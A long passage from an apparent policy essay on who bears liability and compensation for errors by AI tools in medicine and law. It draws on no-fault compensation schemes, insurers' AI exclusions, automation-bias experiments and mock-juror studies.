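A few AI makers have already accepted some of a professional's responsibility. The best-known example is software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether she needs a specialist, with no doctor interpreting the images. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. Paranjape, Schinkel and colleagues noted in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (2019) that a newly launched system of this kind carried malpractice and liability insurance.

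In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software flagged 173 of 198 patients whose disease was serious enough to need a specialist, and cleared 556 of 621 who did not have it. Of the 581 patients it cleared, 25 needed a specialist, a false omission rate of 4.3%. The trial measured the software against targets set in advance, using diagnoses from graders at a specialist centre as the correct answers. No eye doctors examined the same patients in the ordinary way, so the trial does not show how many of the 25 a competent professional would have caught.

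Insurance provides money to pay a claim, but a patient must still prove that the maker is liable. If courts judged the software by its overall error rate, the 25 patients might get nothing despite the policy.

Utah has gone further by letting an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor. It was the first American state to do so, according to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. State and federal law do not normally allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

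When the trial began in January 2026, it covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic also announced malpractice insurance that would cover the AI's decisions much as it would a doctor's. By July the state's medical board wanted the trial halted. The trial was apparently still running in October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) described regulators as letting algorithms handle routine renewals because clinicians are scarce.

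Before the trial, the company reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 496 of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). The figure measures agreement, so it does not show who was right in the other four cases or whether both were wrong in any of the cases where they agreed. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the dangerous error is approving a drug the patient should no longer take. To compare the AI with a competent doctor, Utah would need to know how often each makes that error.

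## The view that victims should be paid without proof of fault

A patient harmed by a tool that makes mistakes less often than a doctor may receive no compensation under the reasonable-error standard, even if the tool's maker carries malpractice insurance. Supporters of no-fault compensation accept that nobody may be to blame for such an error. They think it is more useful to decide who should pay for errors that will happen anyway.

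It is possible to support paying victims without proof of fault and still want to keep negligence law as it is. Sie argues in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that the law of civil wrongs exists to let victims hold wrongdoers to account. In his view, a patient has no claim if nobody breached a duty to her, and making every company in the supply chain strictly liable would abandon that principle. He would instead compensate patients harmed by medical AI through a separate programme, modelled on the American one for vaccine injuries.

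### The American vaccine programme

Congress created the vaccine injury compensation programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several companies out of vaccine making. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not against the vaccine's maker. Special masters, who are officials of a federal court, decide the petition.

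A person seeking compensation for a vaccine injury does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If her injury is listed in an official table and meets the table's conditions, as a severe allergic reaction within four hours can, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can then avoid paying only by proving that something else probably did. For an injury outside the table, she must prove that the vaccine probably caused it.

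The programme gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Awards cover medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. In return, vaccine makers get strong protection from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, about half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs it. It had paid out about $5.7 billion, including roughly $650 million to lawyers, whom it usually pays even when they lose. A decision takes two to three years on average. About 60% of the compensation came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

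Small differences in the rules can greatly change how many claims are paid. A second American programme, for products used in health emergencies, has handled claims over Covid vaccines. It requires stronger proof, gives people only a year to apply and does not pay their lawyers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the programme had received 14,760 claims, decided 8,004 and paid 90.

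### New Zealand's scheme for all injuries

New Zealand has paid for almost all kinds of accidental injury since 1974. Its Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers everyone, regardless of fault, and helps with medical bills, support at home and lost income, according to ACC's *Injury claim statistics*. In exchange, people give up the right to sue for compensation for covered injuries. Gibson (2026), who compares such schemes for Canada, notes that other schemes let patients choose between the scheme and the courts.

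The scheme's definition of medical injury would help the man with the missed tumour. It covers harm from treatment by a registered health professional, and "treatment" includes diagnosis and a failure to treat in time. He would not have to show that the radiologist or the software fell below any standard, but he would have to show that the delay made him worse, because the scheme excludes harm caused wholly or substantially by the underlying illness. A person who follows a chatbot's medical advice at home would probably not qualify, since no health professional treated her. A client who loses her savings gets nothing, because the scheme covers injuries and not financial losses.

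New Zealand used a narrower test from 1992 to 2005. Patients had to show either a medical error, which in effect meant negligence, or a rare and severe complication. Parliament dropped the test because it had brought the search for blame back into a no-fault scheme.

Universal cover is expensive. In the year to June 2025, the ACC spent NZ$5 billion on treatment and rehabilitation and NZ$3 billion on compensation, and ran a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion (ACC, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025). Workers' levies and government money fund its account for medical injuries (ACC, *Financial Condition Report 2025*, 2025), so a company whose device injures patients does not pay more into it.

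### Who pays, and what they do about it

The economic case for paying victims without proof of fault is that someone who pays for every error has a reason to prevent more of them. Suppose a maker's tool reads a million scans a year and misses 500 tumours, each costing the patient $200,000. The maker has already taken every known precaution that is worth its cost, so it owes nothing under negligence law. A $30 million research project might halve the misses. Funding it would save the maker nothing in compensation, although it might win customers. If the maker had to pay for every miss and the project succeeded, it would save $50 million a year.

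This incentive mostly disappears if a common fund pays. Suppose ten such makers pay a flat levy into one fund, which pays for 5,000 misses a year at a total of $1 billion, or $100 a scan. If one maker halves its misses, the fund saves $50 million and the levy falls to $95. That maker saves only $5 million and its competitors share the rest, so it would not spend $30 million on the research. The vaccine tax has the same weakness, because a company pays the same 75 cents however safe its vaccine is.

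A fund that recorded which AI tool was involved in each claim could charge each maker according to its record. New Zealand does something similar for injuries at work. Employers who manage their own staff's claims can get up to 90% off their levy for work injuries, and about 459 employers, with 21% of the national workforce, manage claims this way (Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*).

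Another approach is to have no fund and make each company strictly liable for the harm its system causes. Soyer and Tettenborn propose this for death and personal injury in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, but they propose no new regime for most other losses. Strict liability would keep companies' full incentive to prevent harm, but it would discourage hospitals from using an AI tool that was safer than a doctor if doctors were still liable only for careless errors. New Zealand's scheme avoids that problem because it treats a patient the same way whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

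Cost is the most common objection, and it would be a bigger problem for AI than the vaccine programme suggests. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about two people for every million doses. (HRSA's summary gives one, but its table lists 11,050 awards for 5.65 billion doses.) The hypothetical scan reader with 95% sensitivity missed 10 tumours in 10,000 scans, or 1,000 per million. A levy of a dollar or two per scan would not come close to covering compensation for that many missed tumours.

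No-fault schemes often limit costs by paying each person less. Under the scheme a committee of English MPs proposed for the NHS in 2022, patients would have kept the right to sue, but payments would only have topped up NHS care, not covered full private care, according to the Scottish law firm Balfour+Manson. APIL's *A ‘no-fault’ system for clinical negligence claims will not work for anyone* (2022), written for lawyers who represent injured people, called the committee's inquiry an attempt to pay less for harm. These lawyers would lose work under such a scheme, but their complaint is fair, because a seriously injured patient with a strong negligence claim could get less from the scheme than from a court. A patient in the liability gap would get more.

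### Telling the error from the illness or the market

A no-fault scheme removes the need to prove carelessness, but someone must still decide what caused the harm. This was hard in the vaccine programme when more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, which often becomes noticeable at about the age when children receive several vaccines. Special masters rejected the test cases in 2009 and 2010 after long hearings. The programme dismissed 4,342 petitions over the next two fiscal years.

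Deciding whom to pay is harder still when a tool misses a tumour, because the patient was already ill. Suppose half of these patients would have fared just as badly with an early diagnosis. A fund that paid every patient whose tumour was missed would spend half its money on harm the tool did not cause. A fund that examined each case would need the expert evidence that makes lawsuits slow. A table would be rough, as the vaccine table is, but it could settle some cases in advance by presuming that the tool caused the harm if the tumour is visible on the stored image and the cancer reached a later stage within a year.

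Such a table would work best for tools that do one thing and keep a record. A chatbot user may have described her symptoms badly, ignored part of the answer or asked other chatbots. For legal advice, the fund would have to decide whether the client would otherwise have won her case.

A fund covering financial advice would have to exclude failed forecasts, or it would be insuring people against market losses. It could still cover factual errors, such as a misstated limit on pension contributions.

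### What malpractice insurers have seen

Insurers have a financial stake in whether anyone can estimate the cost of AI errors, because they set premiums by estimating how often a professional will be liable and for how much.

In its 2026 survey, the insurance broker EPIC asked 13 insurers about malpractice claims against lawyers. Together they insure more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American law firms. Seven had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, said insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

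The increase may be small, since it began from almost nothing, and conflicts of interest remain the largest cause of claims. But it suggests there are more claims than the few malpractice suits in court records, because insurers hear about claims long before any trial. Garczynski described the insurance market as relatively stable, though many insurers now ask law firms how they control AI use.

### Silence, exclusions and new cover

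Most liability policies now in force do not mention AI, which insurers call "silent AI". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, says people generally agree that these policies cover AI errors, even though insurers did not price in such errors. For example, a solicitor who fails to notice a case invented by AI has still been careless.

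Insurers are now starting to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard American policy wording, published optional exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Big I, an insurance agents' association, quotes the definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It covers trained systems able to "create content or responses", which clearly includes a chatbot, but lawyers could argue over whether it includes software that only marks a scan "clear".

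The standard forms have a limited effect on professionals because they change general liability policies, which usually exclude professional mistakes anyway. But the insurer W.R. Berkley also wrote an exclusion for professional policies. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), includes any machine-based system that infers how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". That definition would cover almost every tool discussed here, including the scan reader. According to CSIS, the exclusion applies even if someone merely alleges that AI was used.

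The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions across the states by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count includes professional policies, but it measures permission to use an exclusion, not the number of customers who have one. AIG, for example, secured permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

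A professional whose policy excludes AI may have nobody else to cover a loss. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a law firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses a client's $2 million claim could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI.

A few insurers, by contrast, explicitly cover AI failures. In June 2026 CFC (2026) announced that it was adding explicit AI cover to several of its core policies, including professional liability and digital health. It said the cover would address risks including hallucination and model drift, a gradual change in a system's performance. Armilla sells separate cover of up to $25 million per customer for hallucinations and other AI failures, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, according to CSIS.

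### Whether these errors have a price

Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold AI cover since 2018 on terms that come closest to pricing an error rate. It agrees a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the tool performs worse. This requires a defined task and a way to count mistakes, which exist for a tool that reads medical scans but mostly not for a general chatbot. The policy also covers the tool's buyer or maker rather than patients harmed by its mistakes. If the agreed limit is 5% of tumours missed and the tool misses exactly 5%, the policy pays nothing.

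Elsewhere insurers have too little information. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, found that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers commonly use to judge whether they can cover a risk. The largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too uncertain, and customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. The shortage of cover does not come from a lack of demand, since more than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed for the report wanted AI cover and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

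Shared errors raise the price of insurance even when the average loss is known. In the earlier example of 1,000 lawyers who each have a 1% chance of missing a deadline, suppose each missed deadline costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1 million, but the insurer must be ready to pay about $2 million if the lawyers err independently and $100 million if they all rely on one tool. If its investors want 5% a year for keeping that money available, the fair premium is about $1,100 per lawyer in the first case and $6,000 in the second. An insurer can spread the risk across unrelated business, but this is harder if its other customers use the same model.

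The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that AI tools err too often to insure, because a tool with a high but steady error rate would be easier to price than a more accurate one that its maker changes every month. The exclusions are stronger evidence that a no-fault fund for general chatbots could not rely on private insurers alone. CSIS suggests that the federal government cover the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This would make the insurance easier to sell, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost of the makers' worst errors.

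## Does human review catch the errors?

Much of the law on AI advice relies on a person noticing the AI's errors. Under the strict view, a professional must check every output. The maker of a scan reader can invoke the learned intermediary rule only because a doctor stands between its software and the patient. Neither rule specifies how many errors the person must catch.

### When review adds errors

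Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and a professional reviews them all. She catches 300 of the errors. She also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 95 new errors. Clients therefore receive 295 wrong answers instead of 500.

Now suppose the maker improves the tool while the reviewer stays the same, still catching 60% of the errors and spoiling 1% of the correct outputs:

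| Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |

With the best version of the tool, clients would do better if nobody reviewed it. If *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs she spoils, review removes more errors than it adds only when the tool's error rate is above

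*f* / (*c* + *f*) = 0.01 / 0.61 = 1.6%.

If she caught only 30% of the errors, the threshold would rise to 3.2%. As the error rate falls, review becomes poor value before it becomes harmful. If we assume for illustration that review costs $10 per output, each error removed costs about $490 when 500 outputs are wrong and about $4,500 when 200 are.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a radiologist can send extra patients for tests but can't cancel the tool's warnings, any errors she adds are false alarms, which usually do less harm than the missed tumours she catches.

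### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. Researchers measure it by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

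Half the doctors saw the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw them after the researchers had put errors into three. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the first group 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, so if the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it can be. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its starting level.

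*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were even more vulnerable. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers. Both groups also departed from roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions, though some of those departures may have been small, because the ratings are steps on a scale of suspicion.

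Doctors resist bad advice better in some settings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

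*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found worse results in pathology. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments with AI, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The two studies may differ because of how often each AI was right.

All these doctors knew they were in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real consultations, in which a statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors with the chatbot evidently weren't copying it wholesale, although the result doesn't show how many of its errors they noticed.

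### Lawyers and financial staff

The most useful legal experiment concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. Researchers who examined 92 requests found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had rejected none of those six.

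*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, in up to ten minutes per case. The students with AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

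LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports a trial in which 127 law students completed six assignments, some with AI. Their finished work contained three hallucinations when they used Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on legal sources, and 11 when they used OpenAI's o1-preview. These counts include only the hallucinations left in the finished work, so they don't show what share the students caught.

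Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 students had 20 minutes to revise their own legal memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, much as a reviewer can spoil correct outputs.

All these participants were students. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and concluded that nobody has measured how detectable AI errors are in legal work. The fabricated citations in court filings don't show this either, because many of the lawyers responsible had hardly checked anything. There seems to be no controlled study of financial advisers or compliance staff, so FINRA's suggestion that people review AI results has no direct experimental support in finance.

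### Whether the reviewer improves on the tool

A professional can be more accurate with an AI tool than without it, yet no more accurate than the tool alone. The case for requiring human review depends on the professional adding something, so the right comparison is between the professional using the tool and the tool alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start, while others recorded their own answers first. The study followed an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which 50 doctors did barely better with a language model than without one, and the model alone beat both groups. The table compares these results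 with those of the dermatology and default-judgment studies.

| Study | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | about 88% |
| Worledge and colleagues | 88% | 94% | 93% |

The figure for CORA alone is calculated from the published percentages for 192 questions, and the law students' scores are averages over seven legal requirements. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone. That AI's lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance, and so could the law students' lead over their assistant.

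In the three medical studies, the doctors did not measurably improve the AI's score, and on CORA's questions they probably lowered it. But in each of these studies, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to gather those facts and may notice something that never reaches the software. The law students may have done better because they had the whole case file and could check each recommendation against it.

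### Breast screening with fewer human readers

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas, scored each mammogram for risk, and sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the rest, about 90%, to one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to the two groups, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

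| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 64 | 50 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 10,000 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a screening programme that used AI dropped the second human reading for nine scans in ten, and its radiologists did 44% less reading, with no measured rise in missed cancers. Cancers found between screenings numbered 82 with AI and 93 without it. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more.

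The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only two fewer per 10,000 appeared before the next round. The rest of the extra cancers might have appeared later or never caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers most of the extra cancers to be of a kind worth finding early.

The MASAI trial doesn't support screening without people. A radiologist read every scan and also saw the software's marks, so the trial can't separate the errors radiologists caught from those the software helped them avoid. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that this is the only randomised trial to have shown AI increasing cancer detection, and that it tested one system in one country. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German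 study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 screenings against 5.7 without it, but that study wasn't randomised.

The way a screening programme combines people and software matters as much as the software. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million screenings, found about the same detection rate with AI as with two human readers. But where AI acted as an independent reader, the change in the number of women called back for tests ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. This was partly because programmes had different rules for settling disagreements between readers, such as whether one positive reading was enough to call a woman back.

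### What changes the catch rate

Time pressure did not make experts in the pathology experiment abandon right answers more often, but when they did abandon one under pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off. The professors who ran the Minnesota trial advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or on an artificially tight deadline, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The court's own staff might catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes than the students in the default-judgment study did, because the students had more than twice as long for each case.

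**Order of reading.** Overall scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues didn't differ significantly by order, but doctors who saw the AI's view first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so this shows which order suits a mostly accurate tool. When the tool is wrong, a doctor who has already committed to an answer might be harder to mislead. The order can also affect the AI. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to drift toward them. An AI influenced in this way will tend to repeat the doctor's mistakes.

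**Explanations.** Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 8 of 23 instances if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they saw no support. Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when they saw support, in 77% of instances against 34%. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of these gaps. Still, a citation can apparently make a wrong answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. The quotations in the default-judgment study worked better, probably because they came from the documents the students were reviewing.

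Prompts that make people stop and think also have mixed effects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts missed the fewest errors with prompts about assumptions and the most with "what if" prompts.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was deliberately wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't show which kind of information helped, but a warning about a particular answer at least lets the doctor know which one to check.

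A falsely high accuracy figure can lead reviewers to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated this with AI reviewers, so it is weak evidence about people. When the reviewers were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, but the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the experiments with planted errors, because 30% to 50% of the advice in those experiments was wrong. If a working tool errs once in a hundred outputs, a reviewer who checks 50 a day sees an error about every two days, after about a hundred correct answers in a row. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the imaginary product's credibility with the radiologists.

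Training and experience help less than one might hope. The Pakistani doctors had taken a 20-hour course and were still misled by wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too.

### What radiologists say about themselves

Professionals report little automation bias in themselves. For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and use software that flags bleeding in the head. Four agreed that they look less thoroughly when the software finds nothing, and two said they trust it when it conflicts with their first impression.

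The survey relied on self-reports, and nobody measured how respondents read scans. People may not notice their own automation bias, or may not want to admit it. The answers could also be accurate for this tool, because users learn to doubt a tool that often raises false alarms. Only 12 of the 65 respondents thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. That doubt protects them from wrong advice but may also lead them to dismiss some correct advice.

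Legal worries were common. Twenty-one respondents said they feel legally vulnerable if they override the software, and one wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". Twenty said that frequent false alarms make them second-guess their decisions. If fear of a lawsuit leads a radiologist to accept an alert she thinks is false, the law is adding to the cases where her review makes the result worse.

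### When a duty of review reduces harm

Review works best when the reviewer can check an output against a source the tool didn't produce, with less effort than redoing the task. Debt files and databases of court decisions allow this kind of check. It usually doesn't catch omissions because, as Williams notes, a reviewer can find a controlling case missing from the draft only by redoing the research. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical AI systems were omissions.

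When reviewers can't realistically catch an error, a duty of review mainly determines who is blamed for it. Under New York's court rules, as Williams describes them, a lawyer's signature makes her personally responsible for whatever the tool produced, but it doesn't show that her review was effective. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed hallucinations despite her firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

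Even with a duty to review, the victim may not be compensated either. If a hospital skips a required review and a patient is harmed, she must show that a review would probably have prevented the harm. She can do that if such reviews catch 60% of errors, but not from the statistics alone if they catch 35%, as when CORA's sources looked convincing. If the doctor did review the advice and accepted it, the doctor can argue that most competent colleagues would have accepted it too. That is a strong defence under the Bolam test unless the error was as obvious as the ones in *Penney*. If that defence succeeds, the patient is in the liability gap even though a person reviewed the output.

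A duty on the hospital or firm would fit the evidence better than one on the individual reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The reviewer controls little of this, because her employer decides how long her queue is, when she sees the AI's answer and whether it comes with a warning.

An employer can also measure the catch rate by planting known errors. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can overstate how often staff catch natural ones. The test should also include correct outputs, to measure how many of them staff make wrong. If staff make more outputs wrong than they correct, the employer would do better to limit review to the outputs most likely to be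 wrong, but a duty to check every output would forbid that.

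## How mock jurors and medical experts judge professionals who use AI

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether a reviewer who missed an error was careless. In Germany, a judge decides, and normally relies heavily on a medical expert appointed by the court. Few cases about medical AI have reached trial, so researchers have asked members of the public and doctors to judge hypothetical ones.

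### Accepting or rejecting a drug dose

In their 2019 grid, Price, Gerke and Cohen predicted that a doctor's liability would depend on whether she gave standard care, not on whether she followed the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI tool, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

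Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with doctors at four German university hospitals. Their analysis covers 2,808 people. Higher ratings mean that the decision seemed more reasonable:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
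|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected it and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected it and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints 60.07 for the German doctors' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

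All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice, and classed the two as equivalent. But their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points on the doctors' scale. The German doctors could have preferred accepting by as much as 0.75 points, so "equivalent" somewhat overstates the result for them. In 2020 the Americans showed a small but significant preference for accepting.

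In 2020, Americans rated either dose the patient received 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and they rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the other. Both preferences remained in 2023, but they fell to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal advantage of following AI would grow as its use became more common, but the advantage in these ratings shrank to about a third of its earlier size. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, which may explain part of the fall.

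Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all their groups cared about both standard care and following the AI, but this is less clear for the German doctors. Their ratings depended significantly on whether the decision agreed with the AI, but not on whether the dose was standard. If court-appointed experts thought the same way, following the AI would protect a German doctor more than following usual practice. But the sample of 248 is small, and hospital doctors may lack the experience of experts who regularly advise courts. The German doctors were also more lenient than the public, rating the decisions 0.67 points higher than the Americans did.

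Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so they don't show whether having the tool lowers a doctor's risk of a lawsuit. An average rating of 5 also doesn't establish what verdict a jury would reach.

### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked participants whether a radiologist had met her duty of care, a yes-or-no question closer to the one a jury answers. The 1,334 participants were adults living in the United States whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer.

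Each participant saw one of five versions of the case. In two of them the researchers also disclosed an error rate. Some participants learned that 1% of the AI's "clear" results were wrong (its false omission rate), and others that 50% of its alarms were false (its false discovery rate). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient:

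| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

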